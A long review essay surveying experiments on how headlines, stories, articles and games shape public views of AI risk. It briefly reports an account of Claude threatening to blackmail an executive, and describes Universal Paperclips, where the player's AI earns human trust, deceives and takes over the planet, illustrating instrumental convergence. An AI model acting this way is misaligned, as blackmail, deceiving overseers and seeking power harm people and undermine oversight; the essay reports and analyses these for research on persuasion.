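"Capability" was a poor measure because the question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a harm. Someone who thinks AI could help to create a deadly virus, but that governments will prevent it, has no clear way to answer. After the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi realised that the question might be mixing up likelihood and severity. In May they asked instead how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

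The headlines therefore had their clearest effect on the vaguest question. They persuaded people that AI could cause a catastrophe, but not necessarily that one would happen within ten years. Because the control group read nothing, part of the rise may have come from spending a minute thinking about AI.

Results were mixed on whether existential-risk headlines distract people from immediate harms. The table shows how the headlines changed ratings of those harms, with p-values corrected for multiple tests (p below 0.05 counts as significant).

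| Question about immediate harms | First asked | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 in February (p < 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | +0.14 in June (p = 0.56) | the same result |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | +0.36 in May (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | −0.42 in May (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

Only the fall of 0.42 points in May supports the critics, and it did not recur in June. The June figures make a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. The February rise is evidence against their view, because people who read about extinction also became more inclined to believe that AI could cause ordinary harms. These results give campaigners some reassurance about the effect of a single set of headlines. Years of coverage that crowds out other subjects could still distract people, and experiments of this kind would not detect it.

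In every group, people thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Yet they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange because an existential harm would be a catastrophe for all humanity. Perhaps many people rated lost jobs and misinformation so near the top of the scale that they had no room to rate a catastrophe much higher.

### One victim or many

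People often respond more strongly to one person in trouble than to many, which psychologists call the identifiable-victim effect. A charity appeal that shows one hungry child uses this effect. Ward and Noetel tested whether it also applies to AI, in an experiment Ward led as an honours thesis.

The study's 1,794 participants, recruited through Prolific in the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one short story about a harm from AI. The stories covered biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one that described the scale of the problem with statistics. Concern about AI rose after every story, but it rose significantly more after the versions about a single victim. The study had no control group, so the difference between versions is more informative than the overall rise.

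Ward and Noetel attribute the advantage to vividness, because participants rated the single-victim stories as more vivid. They tested this with a mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a message into two parts:

total effect = direct effect + (a × b).

Here *a* is how much the single-victim version raises vividness ratings, and *b* is how much concern rises with each extra point of vividness among people who read the same version. If the single-victim version raises vividness by 1 point and each extra point is associated with 0.2 points more concern, the analysis attributes 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 points of the effect to vividness.

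The weak part is *b*, because the researchers controlled which version people read but not how vivid each reader found it. Readers may call a story vivid because it alarmed them, and an imaginative person may give high ratings on both questions. A better test would keep the victim the same and vary how vividly the story describes what happens. Without such a test, the evidence that a single victim has an advantage is stronger than the evidence for why.

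Existential risk is hard to convey through stories about individual victims because it has no victims yet and would have billions. Ward and Noetel's most compelling story described one victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was their only invented story, as the others were based on news reports. A story about an imaginary person can evidently be effective, though this one may have succeeded as much because of the nerve agent as because of the victim.

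Their result seems to conflict with that of Zebregs and colleagues, who found that statistics changed beliefs and attitudes more than stories did. Both can be true if concern is more like a feeling than a belief. A campaign could tell one victim's story to make people care about AI-designed weapons and still need statistics to persuade them that such weapons are likely. A story that raises worry far beyond what the evidence supports misinforms its readers.

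### Does it matter how writers describe AI?

Journalists often write that an AI system "thinks" or "decides", and critics worry that such language misleads the public. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Prolific between January and May 2026. The 815 participants answered questions about AI before and after reading a packet of articles seven or eight pages long. Four of the five packets were neutral explanations of either language models (the technology behind chatbots) or recommendation systems (such as Netflix's). Each topic had a humanlike version and a plainer one. For example, one humanlike sentence said that nobody understands "how they think", and the plainer version replaced this with "the mechanisms behind them".

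The wording made no substantial difference. Hou and colleagues compared the humanlike and plainer versions on 13 outcomes, including views on who is responsible when AI causes harm and whether AI will replace doctors. The evidence favoured no effect for 12 of them and was inconclusive for the other.

The fifth packet consisted of three warnings: a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a news report about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of an experiment in which its model Claude threatened to blackmail an executive. Hou and colleagues included it to check that a single reading session could change opinions at all. They chose warnings partly because Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen had reported in *Science Communication* in 2025 that the framing of AI affects Americans' support for its development.

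The 97 people who read the warnings became clearly more negative about AI. On five-point scales, their average rating of its impact on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85, and their confidence in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The answers about society were about 147,000 times more probable if the warnings had an effect than if they had none, and the answers about safety testing were 37 times more probable. Opinions about replacing human workers hardly changed.

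Hou and colleagues tested only whether these readers' answers changed from before to after. But they had assigned people to packets at random, so readers of the neutral packets can serve as an active control group. The comparison makes the effect of the warnings look larger:

| Outcome, five-point scale | Change after warnings | Average change after neutral packets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
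| AI's impact on society is positive | −0.40 | +0.10 | −0.50 |
| Testing can make AI safe | −0.32 | +0.18 | −0.50 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.55 | +0.41 |

The warnings probably made people more worried about losing control of AI, although Hou and colleagues call the result inconclusive. Measured fear appeared to fall slightly, but the statements people judged after reading were stronger than those they judged before. The earlier ones were mild, such as that AI can influence opinions, while the later ones included that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group, but it fell least among those who had read the warnings. That difference is only about half as large when the comparison is with readers of the language-model packets, whose subject was closer to that of the warnings, and Hou and colleagues did not test it.

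This is the most relevant result for late 2026, because participants changed their answers even though worry about AI was already widespread. The packet was also far longer than five headlines. The task took 38 minutes on average, and participants had to answer questions about each article, so the half-point shift is closer to the maximum effect of reading than to the effect on a casual reader.

Older evidence also suggests that substance matters more than presentation. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, a 2021 study using a nationally representative survey, found that people supported AI more after reading about it as social progress than after reading about it as a "Pandora's box". Adding pictures of menacing AIs from films made no difference.

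Favourable messages also change attitudes to AI. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans different accounts of AI's effect on the environment. Positive accounts made people more optimistic about that effect and less supportive of regulation. Worry about AI therefore depends on the mix of messages people see, and companies that sell AI can pay for many of the favourable ones.

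### Readers who already know the subject

Experts may be harder to persuade, as no one has yet shown that a short text can change their views. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience, most of whom had published papers at a leading conference, and 111 took part. They rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading one of four texts.

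One text was an explanation of AI's dangers by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, another was Bill Joy's older warning about new technologies in general, and the third was a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The last, a *Wired* article about preventing misuse of AI, did not mention existential risk and served as the baseline. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the increase could have been due to chance, and the dramatic scenario raised concern no more than the *Wired* article did.

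Field suggests that experts hold one of two coherent worldviews, in which AI is either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent, and that a short reading cannot change either. Some participants' comments fit this. One dismissed a text as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another objected to predicting the future from a graph. Both were arguing against what they had read, which absorption is supposed to prevent.

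The experiment was too small to be conclusive. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text if they were evenly divided. Without adjusting for participants' earlier answers, a comparison between two groups of that size could reliably detect only effects of about 0.8 SD, several times the effect headlines had on the public. Some participants also had little room to become more concerned, since 77% agreed beforehand that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

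AI experts can be unfamiliar with arguments about AI's risks. Of the experts in the sample, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Experts who knew the term better were somewhat less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated. Field takes this as a sign that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, but it is just as plausible that worrying about AI leads people to read more about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship on AI risk, which would strengthen the link under either explanation.

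### Paid readers and chosen stories

All the AI experiments described here measured opinions straight after the reading, and none included a follow-up weeks later. Long-term studies of stories on other subjects are encouraging, but there are few of them.

The participants also read the texts because researchers asked them to. Hoes and Gilardi, Ward and Noetel, and Hou and colleagues all recruited paid participants from Prolific. Hou and colleagues paid each participant $16.50 and excluded 85 of 900 responses, mainly for poor scores on the reading test. This is a sensible way to measure how a text affects its readers, but a campaign also has to get people to read it. If an article raises concern by 0.2 SD among its readers and one in ten people who see the link reads it, the average effect on everyone who sees the link is 0.02 SD.

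Stories may have an advantage that these experiments cannot measure. People seek out stories for pleasure, and Green and Appel describe a study of weight-loss messages in which participants spent longer on articles with individual cases than on articles with general figures. A story that persuades no better than a factual article could still change more minds if more people finish it. But a story about AI risk, or a documentary such as *The AI Doc*, may mostly attract people who are already worried.

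## What interaction adds to a message

A game about AI risk usually takes more work to make than an article and more time to finish. The extra effort is worthwhile if playing persuades people more than reading the same content does, or if the game reaches people who would never read the article. Researchers have often tested whether playing is more persuasive than reading, but rarely with AI risk as the subject.

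### How taking part might persuade

*Against All Odds*, a browser game about refugees, illustrates most of the proposed mechanisms. The player has to flee an unnamed country after a military coup. The secret police demand signed declarations of support for the regime, and a player who refuses goes to prison or dies, then has to repeat the level. Later, staying with an injured friend on a mountain path has the same result. Players learn that refugees have few real choices by trying the alternatives and failing, rather than by reading it in an article.

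Players also make these decisions themselves, so someone who leaves the friend behind may feel responsible for it, while a reader of the same scene would not (agency). Players may come up with reasons for what they did, and people tend to argue less with their own reasons (self-persuasion).

Another mechanism is personal relevance. Psychological closeness is how near an event feels to one's own life in time, place, likelihood and social connection. According to construal-level theory, people pay more attention to information about close events than about distant ones. An event that happens to "you" in a game might therefore feel closer than one that happens to a stranger in a news story.

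Interaction has drawbacks too. Working out which button to press takes players' attention away from the message. Players can also get better at a game without understanding what it is meant to teach. In *Against All Odds*, players have two minutes to pack a bag, and someone who improves may have learned only how to pack in time. In a game about an AI laboratory, a player could likewise learn which options avoid the bad ending without believing that a real laboratory faces the same choice.

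### Playing compared with reading or watching

Games seem to change attitudes. *Video games and attitude change* (Kolek, Ropovik and colleagues, 2023) combined studies of narrative games on many subjects. The average effect on explicit attitudes, which people report themselves, was 0.24 SD, based on 101 results. The average effect on implicit attitudes, which researchers infer from measures such as how quickly people sort words, was 0.36 SD, but this is based on only 18 results.

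Kolek and colleagues judged half the studies to be at high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in their methods could have distorted the results. They found little sign that journals had published only the successes, but the average could still be wrong because of those flaws. The average also does not separate the effect of play from the effect of the story in a narrative game. Meta-analyses of ordinary persuasive stories report effects on attitudes of about 0.1 to 0.4 SD, so the average of 0.24 SD for games is not evidence that they change attitudes more than stories do.

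A fairer test compares a game with the same content in another form. *Investigating the Effects of a Persuasive Digital Game* (2018) reports three such experiments with the game *Against All Odds*, each measuring willingness to help refugees. In the first, 131 students played the game, watched a television programme about refugees, read a newspaper interview with two refugees, or did none of these. In the second, 94 students played the game, read a description of its events, or did neither. Willingness to help did not differ substantially between groups in either experiment. Students who read or watched were more absorbed than those who played, even though reading took about two and a half minutes and playing about fifteen.

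The third experiment isolated interaction most cleanly. At two Dutch secondary schools, 161 pupils either played the game or watched an edited recording of someone playing it. Players felt more strongly than viewers that they were the main character, by 0.32 SD, but that feeling did not make them more willing to help. Willingness rose slightly among viewers and fell slightly among players. Operating the game may have distracted players from its message, though the experiments did not measure what anyone remembered.

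The first two experiments had only about 30 people per group, enough to reliably detect differences of roughly 0.7 SD. *Interactive Narratives Affecting Social Change* (Steinemann, Iten and colleagues, 2017) had a similar result with a larger sample. It randomly assigned 634 people to an interactive or a non-interactive story. In this yoked design, people who could not choose received the version of the story that someone else's choices had produced, so both groups saw the same events. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they helped others afterwards. Assuming equal group sizes, the study could reliably detect an effect of about 0.22 SD, so interaction may still have had a smaller effect. In a dissertation, Iten also failed to replicate earlier positive findings about choice. A further experiment suggested that players find choices meaningful when those choices have consequences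 and involve other people or moral questions.

Some comparisons favour games. Peng, Lee and Heeter (2010) found that people who played *Darfur is Dying*, about a humanitarian crisis in Sudan, were more willing to help than people who read about the crisis or watched the game. *Play to Win Over* (Jacobs, 2016), a study of 237 people, compared a game about forced labour in Uzbek cotton fields with a video clip on the same subject. Attitudes to the workload of cotton picking, one of three attitudes measured, changed more among players. Attitudes also changed more among people aware of the game's intent, as a demand effect would predict.

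The form of interaction may matter more than the amount. In *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 43 people the same five arguments for recycling or public transport as an essay, a chatbot conversation or a text-based game. The subject had become more important to 79% of chatbot users, 29% of essay readers and 14% of game players, by their own account. People's reports of how they have changed are unreliable, and each group had only 14 or 15 people. On a quiz a day later, chatbot users averaged 2.9 correct answers out of 5, players 2.6 and readers 2.1, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

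The game may have felt less interactive than intended because players, according to the logs, read about 1,900 words from the system and entered about 40, mostly by picking from a menu. Chatbot users read about 530 words and typed 150. Seven people in the game group raised doubts about realism, and none in the essay group did. One complained that everything turned out "positive and smooth". Rewarding every sensible choice may make the problem look easier than it is, which would be a particular drawback in a game about a danger that experts don't know how to solve.

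### Writing oneself into the story

The strongest recent evidence for interaction comes from a writing task. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a web application in which people write a story about their own lives after something goes wrong, while an AI system suggests text. The researchers tested it on cuts to American science funding and cyberattacks on satellites, but not on AI risk.

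Participants first answer questions about their circumstances and daily routine. Four AI agents (programs that each give a language model a separate job) then use the answers:

- The Initializer writes an opening that fits the participant's life, such as a card payment failing during their usual shopping trip.
- The Predictor forecasts how the event would affect that person.
- The Storyteller combines the opening and the forecast into a plot.
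- The Autocompleter suggests the next few words whenever the writer pauses.

Participants see the opening but not the plot, and can accept or ignore each suggestion. Across both experiments, they accepted about 17% of 23,496 suggestions. In early tests, users objected when the system completed "I was..." with an emotion they did not feel, so Ashkinaze and colleagues instructed it to leave thoughts and feelings to the writer.

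The first experiment, in April 2026, had 1,007 American participants, recruited through Prolific and matched to the population by age, sex and party. One group spent about six minutes writing about a 14-month wait to see a specialist, caused by cuts to grants for training doctors. A second group read an expert-written story about an immune therapy that cured a girl's cancer. A third used the same writing system as the first to write about an unrelated subject, either meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours. The second experiment, in August, had 894 participants. This time the first group had seven minutes to write about a satellite attack that disrupted their day, and the second read an expert-written NATO scenario about such an attack.

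The table shows how much higher the As-If Machine group scored than each control group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome and control group | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, against expert-written story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, against expert-written story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

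Closeness rose by almost the same amount in both experiments, but the effect on attitudes, relative to the expert-written story, was more than three times as large for satellites as for science funding. In the satellite experiment, people in the As-If Machine group rated the subject as more important and were also more willing to oppose a politician who proposed cuts. Their willingness averaged 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 59 among readers of the expert-written story.

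These differences cannot all be credited to writing. The group that wrote about celebrities received no information about the policy, so its lower scores partly reflect the missing content. Readers of the expert-written story received relevant content, but in the first experiment they read about a success of science, while the writers imagined a harm from cutting it. No group read a personalised story without helping to write it, so the experiments cannot show whether writing adds anything to personalisation. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the parts of the intervention separately.

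A sense of control does not seem to explain the effect. Among people who used the As-If Machine to write about the policy, those who felt more control over the story were no more supportive of the policy, nor were those who accepted more of the AI's text. Their general opinion of AI made no clear difference either, which is useful for anyone hoping to warn people about AI with such a system.

Some writers focused on their own predicament rather than the policy. About 13% of the substantive complaints in the first experiment were about this. One person wrote about science funding in their own life more than "the overall funding of science". In the second experiment, some said the story portrayed disruption without explaining how better security would have prevented it. A story about losing one's job to AI could easily have the same weakness, because it can make unemployment feel close without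 giving the reader a view on what governments should do.

Details also had mixed effects. The 14-month wait helped some people picture the consequences of funding cuts but gave others a specific claim to reject. One participant found the satellite scenario "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Such complaints were more common in the satellite experiment, yet attitudes changed more there, so some disbelief evidently did not prevent persuasion.

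Ashkinaze and colleagues measured everything immediately after the task. The effect on satellite attitudes is large for a seven-minute exercise, but nobody knows whether it lasted until the next day.

### Why familiar issues moved less

The As-If Machine made attitudes toward science funding more supportive than the expert-written story did, but only among people who knew little about the subject. Ashkinaze and colleagues had asked participants beforehand to rate their familiarity with it from 1 to 7. The difference was 0.32 SD among those who answered 1 or 2 and zero among everyone else. For satellites, the corresponding differences were 0.68 and 0.47 SD, and the gap between them could have been due to chance.

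Someone who has followed a debate for years has probably already heard about the consequences and settled on an opinion, often one that fits their politics. Ashkinaze and colleagues call such attitudes "crystallized" and give several signs that they were more common for science funding than for satellite cybersecurity. A search of American national news over two years found 493 stories that mentioned science funding and 17 that mentioned satellite or space cybersecurity. In the control groups, ideology explained 3.9% of the variation in attitudes to science funding and 0.7% for satellites. In the first experiment, on science funding, participants also mentioned their existing views roughly twice as often.

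This explanation is plausible but untested, because no one randomly varied how settled people's opinions were. The two experiments also used different attitude questions. The science funding experiment had only two, one of which was about how much American science had benefited the respondent personally. The satellite experiment had seven, chosen partly to leave more room for scores to rise.

By late 2026, AI risk resembled science funding more than satellite security, because it was constantly in the news and American liberals had become much more worried about it than conservatives. The smaller effect of 0.16 SD is therefore the safer guide to what a similar exercise about AI might achieve. The effect may be larger for specific dangers that get less coverage and for audiences who have not followed the subject. At the Harvard event on AI extinction, newcomers raised their estimates more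 often than experts did.

### Whether closeness changed the attitudes

Ashkinaze and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect on attitudes came through closeness. For science funding, compared with the expert-written story, the result was

total effect (0.16) = effect through closeness (0.17) + everything else (−0.01).

Closeness appears to account for the whole effect, but the analysis cannot establish that it caused the change. As with vividness in Ward and Noetel's study, closeness was not randomly assigned; only the task was. Some people may have called science funding relevant to their lives because they already supported it. Ashkinaze and colleagues calculated that an unmeasured factor influencing both closeness and support would have to be moderately strong to remove the estimated effect through closeness, but they could not rule out such a factor.

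The two control groups give another reason to doubt the mediation analysis. Subtracting the rows of the table shows that, compared with unrelated writing, the expert-written stories raised closeness by 0.44 SD for science funding and 0.52 SD for satellites. Across all participants, each additional SD of closeness was associated with 0.41 SD more support on science funding and 0.62 SD more on satellites. If closeness caused those differences, the stories should have raised support by about 0.18 and 0.32 SD. The actual differences were about −0.06 and 0.12 SD. Either making an issue feel close changes attitudes less than the mediation analysis suggests, or something else about the expert-written stories reduced support.

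A campaign that measures only whether AI risk "feels real" to players could therefore report a large success while leaving their policy views almost unchanged. Extinction is also difficult to convey with the As-If Machine, which traces consequences through a person's ordinary day. Lost work or an unfair automated decision would fit that format much better.

### When removing the text makes no difference

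Designers disagree about how openly a persuasive game should state its message. *Studying Variations of a Game about Wealth Inequality* tested this with two versions of *Other People's Money*, a game in which players stack blocks representing the cost of huge public projects and compare them with the wealth of the 400 richest Americans. One version included short texts that gave information and encouraged reflection, while the other had only the interactive display.

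About 300 Americans, matched to the population by age, gender and political affiliation, played the game online. Afterwards they were more in favour of government action to reduce inequality. Neither the version they played nor their tendency to resist being told what to think made a significant difference. Their politics did not either, although the designer had expected the text to annoy conservatives.

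Everyone in the study played some version, so the overall change has the usual weaknesses of a before-and-after result, including a possible demand effect. The comparison between versions is more informative, but with about 150 people in each, it was probably too small to detect an effect much below 0.3 SD. Both versions were interactive and the comparison tested the effect of adding text to a game, so the study doesn't show what interaction adds to a text.

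Even so, the result is a counterexample to the idea that games persuade mainly through their writing. In smaller test sessions, the display itself shocked players by showing them how large the sums were. Yet the game did not make people better at estimating what large projects cost. They seem to have accepted the designer's conclusion without gaining the sense of scale that was meant to support it. An AI-risk game could similarly raise support for regulation without making players better at judging how dangerous a particular system is.

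### Whether using AI changes views of AI

Two experiments from early 2023, when few people had used a chatbot, suggest that dealing with a real AI system does much less than change what people think of AI in general. One might expect a broader effect if experiencing something persuades people more than reading about it.

*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) studied 220 people in April 2023. About half had a short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. Those who talked to it feared it less, enjoyed it more and became more realistic about its abilities. They also became less afraid of AI in familiar, concrete uses such as medicine, but their fears about more abstract or speculative uses and their hopes for what AI could do for society did not change. With about 110 people in each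 group, the study could have missed modest effects. It also measured the effects of a first encounter with a chatbot, which most people had already had by 2026.

The other experiment was larger and measured attitudes several days later. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv in which either a human manager or an "AI boss" assigned tasks to more than 1,500 American workers recruited from an online labour platform. The workers answered three surveys. The first recorded their views on letting algorithms replace officials in decisions such as granting parole or allocating food stamps. Three days later they learned whether they had got the better-paid job they wanted and who had decided. In reality everyone did the same work, reading and classifying eight expert comments. Depending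 on the group, the comments were mostly favourable to AI, mostly unfavourable, or about fashion.

Four to seven days later, the workers answered another survey that appeared to come from a different employer, which made it harder for them to guess its purpose. Having an algorithm as a boss had not changed their views on using AI in government, whether or not it had given them the job they wanted. They had noticed that their boss was an algorithm, because those with an algorithmic boss were less satisfied with their assignment and put less effort into the work.

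Reading the comments did change workers' views. Those who read favourable comments were 12 percentage points more likely than the fashion group to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and those who read unfavourable comments were 8 points less likely. These were among the larger shifts, and views on parole barely changed.

People may not connect an annoying episode at work with how a government should use AI, whereas the comments made that connection easier by discussing AI's effects on society. The writers who became absorbed in their own medical appointments had a similar difficulty. A game that lets players experience an AI failure may therefore still need to explain in words how the failure relates to real systems and the rules that govern them.

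The workers did not just read the comments but had to classify each one and say which was most persuasive. Margalit and Raviv did not test whether that activity helped. After reading unfavourable comments, workers who had been favourable to AI became less so, while those who were already sceptical hardly changed their views. By late 2026, far more of the public was sceptical.

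## Games about AI risk and what is known of their effects

Browser games about AI catastrophe have been popular since at least 2017, and students and AI researchers have acted out races between AI laboratories in role-playing exercises. Players learn what the rules reward and then see the consequences of pursuing it, which is how these games make much of their argument. Researchers have done little to measure what players think afterwards. The evaluations with published figures concern biased or unreliable AI, and the largest included 42 students in its analysis.

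### Playing the machine

*Universal Paperclips* is based on a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips* traces to a 2003 paper. In the thought experiment, well-meaning programmers mistakenly give a superintelligent machine the top goal of making paperclips. The machine has no hostility toward people, but they are in its way as it begins "transforming first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories.

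The game opens with a single button that makes one paperclip. An essay in VICE describes the rest of the game. The player sells paperclips, buys machines to make more, and earns "Trust" from human supervisors, who then grant the player more power. Soon the player trades stocks, buys out competitors and hypnotises customers. One upgrade solves climate change, but its only use is to earn more Trust. Eventually the humans hand over the planet, and the player turns them and everything else on it into paperclips. Probes that copy themselves then do the same to the rest of the universe.

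These rules illustrate instrumental convergence, in which very different goals lead AI systems to seek the same things, such as power. The player deceives and conquers because each step is a good way to get more paperclips, though nobody orders it. Lantz, the designer, thinks an addictive game lets people feel what it is like to be "fully compelled by an arbitrary goal".

Players can easily miss this argument or take away a different one. Business Insider, where several staff were hooked on the game, reminded readers that they were simulating human extinction while having fun. The VICE essayist felt fear and grief in the final minutes, but drew a lesson mostly about how markets, governments and the media lose sight of their purpose. Some of the rules also conflict with the runaway growth in Bostrom's scenario, since a player who chooses the wrong upgrades can be stuck for days.

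### Racing against rivals

In 2018 the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) released *Superintelligence*, a free modification of the strategy game *Civilization V*. A civilisation that invests in AI can win by building a superintelligence. But the risk of a rogue superintelligence grows as civilisations pursue AI, and everyone loses if safety research does not keep up. A careful player can therefore lose because of other players' carelessness.

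CSER's *Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing exercise that puts four to twelve players on both sides of such a race and usually lasts about four hours. Shahar Avin, a CSER researcher, conceived it after taking part in a three-person role-play in 2017 that "did not end well". *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes an early version and gives its purposes as educating people, raising awareness and exploring plausible futures.

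*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes the game's rules. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. In each turn, which represents two years, every team chooses two policy actions and divides up its AI research without knowing the others' choices. A facilitator then resolves all the choices at once. A team that uses one of its two actions on a safety agreement has to give up something else, and it can't be sure that its rivals are doing the same.

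The paper draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Its evidence comes from the exercise's three senior facilitators. A specialist in eliciting expert judgement questioned them about what they had seen, and they recalled international agreements that emerged and then came under strain, cyberattacks that mattered a great deal, and crises that suddenly changed the course of a game. In an earlier version of the paper, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) also reported that no team had delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of safety fears.

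These observations come from people who help run the game, and they describe how players behaved without measuring whether anyone's attitude changed. CSER does want to change attitudes, by making transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible" to policy teams and students. It surveys participants before and after the exercise, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues described a paper on those evaluations as forthcoming, but no results had been found by late 2026.

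The Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences (HvA) ran a three-hour game called *Age of Intelligence* for thirty students and staff on 3 December 2024. Five teams represented major powers and technology companies, while one player was an environmental activist and another an investigative journalist. The organisers planned to interview players, but no findings have appeared.

### One play of *The Choice Before Us*

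*The Choice Before Us* condenses a similar race into a single-player browser game. Its designer, who gave only the name Nick when introducing it on the forum LessWrong, made it for a contest run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Entries had to engage with the ideas in the essay *Keep the Future Human* and inspire action for AI safety, so the designer knew the game's conclusion before writing its rules.

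The player starts with a small AI laboratory and expands it, much as in *Universal Paperclips*. A rival then appears and steals the laboratory's resources if the player builds too slowly, which encourages the player to speed up. But if the player builds too fast without working on alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend), everyone loses. The player has to find a pace between the two, and the rival keeps narrowing the range of paces that work.

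Late in the game, the player can support or oppose a proposed safety framework, which offers another way out. If it passes, the rival will probably cheat and be shut down. The pressure continues even then, because the world has come to depend on the laboratory's advances in medicine, materials and climate technology. The player wins by building "Tool AI", which is limited in scope and helps people instead of replacing them. As the AI grows more powerful, the game's interface starts to misbehave, which is meant to make misalignment feel real.

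In the game, a player who has struggled to be both fast and careful has a selfish reason to want a rule that also binds the rival. An article could explain in two sentences why a company might welcome regulation of its whole industry, but the player may come to want that regulation before hearing an argument for it.

It is unknown whether this happens, because the only evidence on players is a handful of comments under Nick's post. One person enjoyed realising that they had been unlocking and boosting A, G and I separately to "level up". In the essay, the letters stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence, and the danger lies in combining all three. Another tried the game for about a minute, found the slowly appearing text annoying and expected to be confused about what was going on. Nick hoped to reach friends and relatives who have heard of alignment but don't see why it matters, whereas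 most LessWrong readers already do.

### Arguing with the machine

In CivAI's *We Need to Talk*, the player speaks aloud to AI characters and tries to persuade them to make the right decision. Some conversations are domestic, such as one with a character who wants to avoid rehab. A longer storyline, *The Orion Project*, shows people losing control of a superhuman AI. In its fourth episode, the player talks to Eric, the chief executive of BrainAI, who has realised that his company's system may be dangerous. Eric doesn't want to upset the board or fall behind competitors by pausing, though pausing seems the obvious choice. He also wants to lead what he sees as humanity's greatest achievement.

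CivAI hopes players will conclude that AI is already startlingly capable and that developing it safely will require many people to make hard decisions. The game provides real evidence of AI's capabilities, since the player hears an actual AI system argue back, but its case for the second conclusion depends on a fictional plot. CivAI also made the characters behave as if they had goals, so a character that shouts or cries to get its way shows how AI can act when designed to, but gives little evidence of how it would act otherwise.

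The format has some promise because it combines an encounter with AI and an explicit discussion of AI's effects. The encounter alone did little in the experiment with an algorithmic boss. CivAI's account of the game contains no data on whether players' views change.

### Does the game assume what it should show?

Building too fast in *The Choice Before Us* ends in disaster because the designer wrote that rule. Another designer could make an equally absorbing game in which fast laboratories cure cancer and cautious ones let patients die. Players could not learn how dangerous real AI is from the results of either game, however many times they played.

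This objection has most force against claims about probability. The chance of a catastrophe that comes about through a race can be written as

P(catastrophe) = P(race) × P(neglect of safety, if there is a race) × P(disaster, if safety is neglected).

Suppose a race is 80% likely and would give laboratories a 50% chance of neglecting safety. The overall risk of disaster is 20% if neglect leads to disaster half the time, but only 0.4% if it does so 1% of the time. A game in which neglect always ends the world sets the probability that neglect leads to disaster at 100%, so players cannot learn the true probability by playing.

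The designers' best answer is that they are making a different point. Lantz told Bailiwick Express that Bostrom's thought experiment shows that a disaster is possible, and that people often mistake this for a claim that it is likely. Lantz is optimistic about AI and did not set out to warn anyone. Nick likewise calls *The Choice Before Us* "not a simulation" and admits making trade-offs for fun, but wanted its mechanics to represent real problems of competition and coordination. On this view, a game can teach the middle factor of the equation by letting players see how several sensible choices can together produce a result that nobody wants. Even someone who thinks AI is harmless can follow that reasoning.

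Experiments with simple games can produce results that are not just written into the rules. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants raced an opponent by choosing SAFE or UNSAFE in each round. In a sample round from the instructions, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and advanced 1.5 steps, while the safe player earned 0.6 points and advanced one step. Nobody had to choose UNSAFE, but, as the title indicates, participants who fell behind were more inclined to choose it.

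A game's designers choose its payoffs, and a real company whose customers would leave after an accident might gain much less from cutting corners. The designers of *Intelligence Rising* also sped up AI progress on purpose, and players had only an afternoon to see something happen. The players' failure to delay risky AI is therefore weak evidence about what real executives would do. A game's rules can also encourage unjustified optimism. In *The Choice Before Us*, the safety framework tends to catch a cheating rival, which could give a player too much faith in enforcement.

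The designers' answer also describes what a careful player should conclude, but most players may conclude something else. Labelling a story as fiction did not make Green and Brock's readers discount it. Players may similarly raise their estimate of the risk of extinction after a game meant only to explain incentives.

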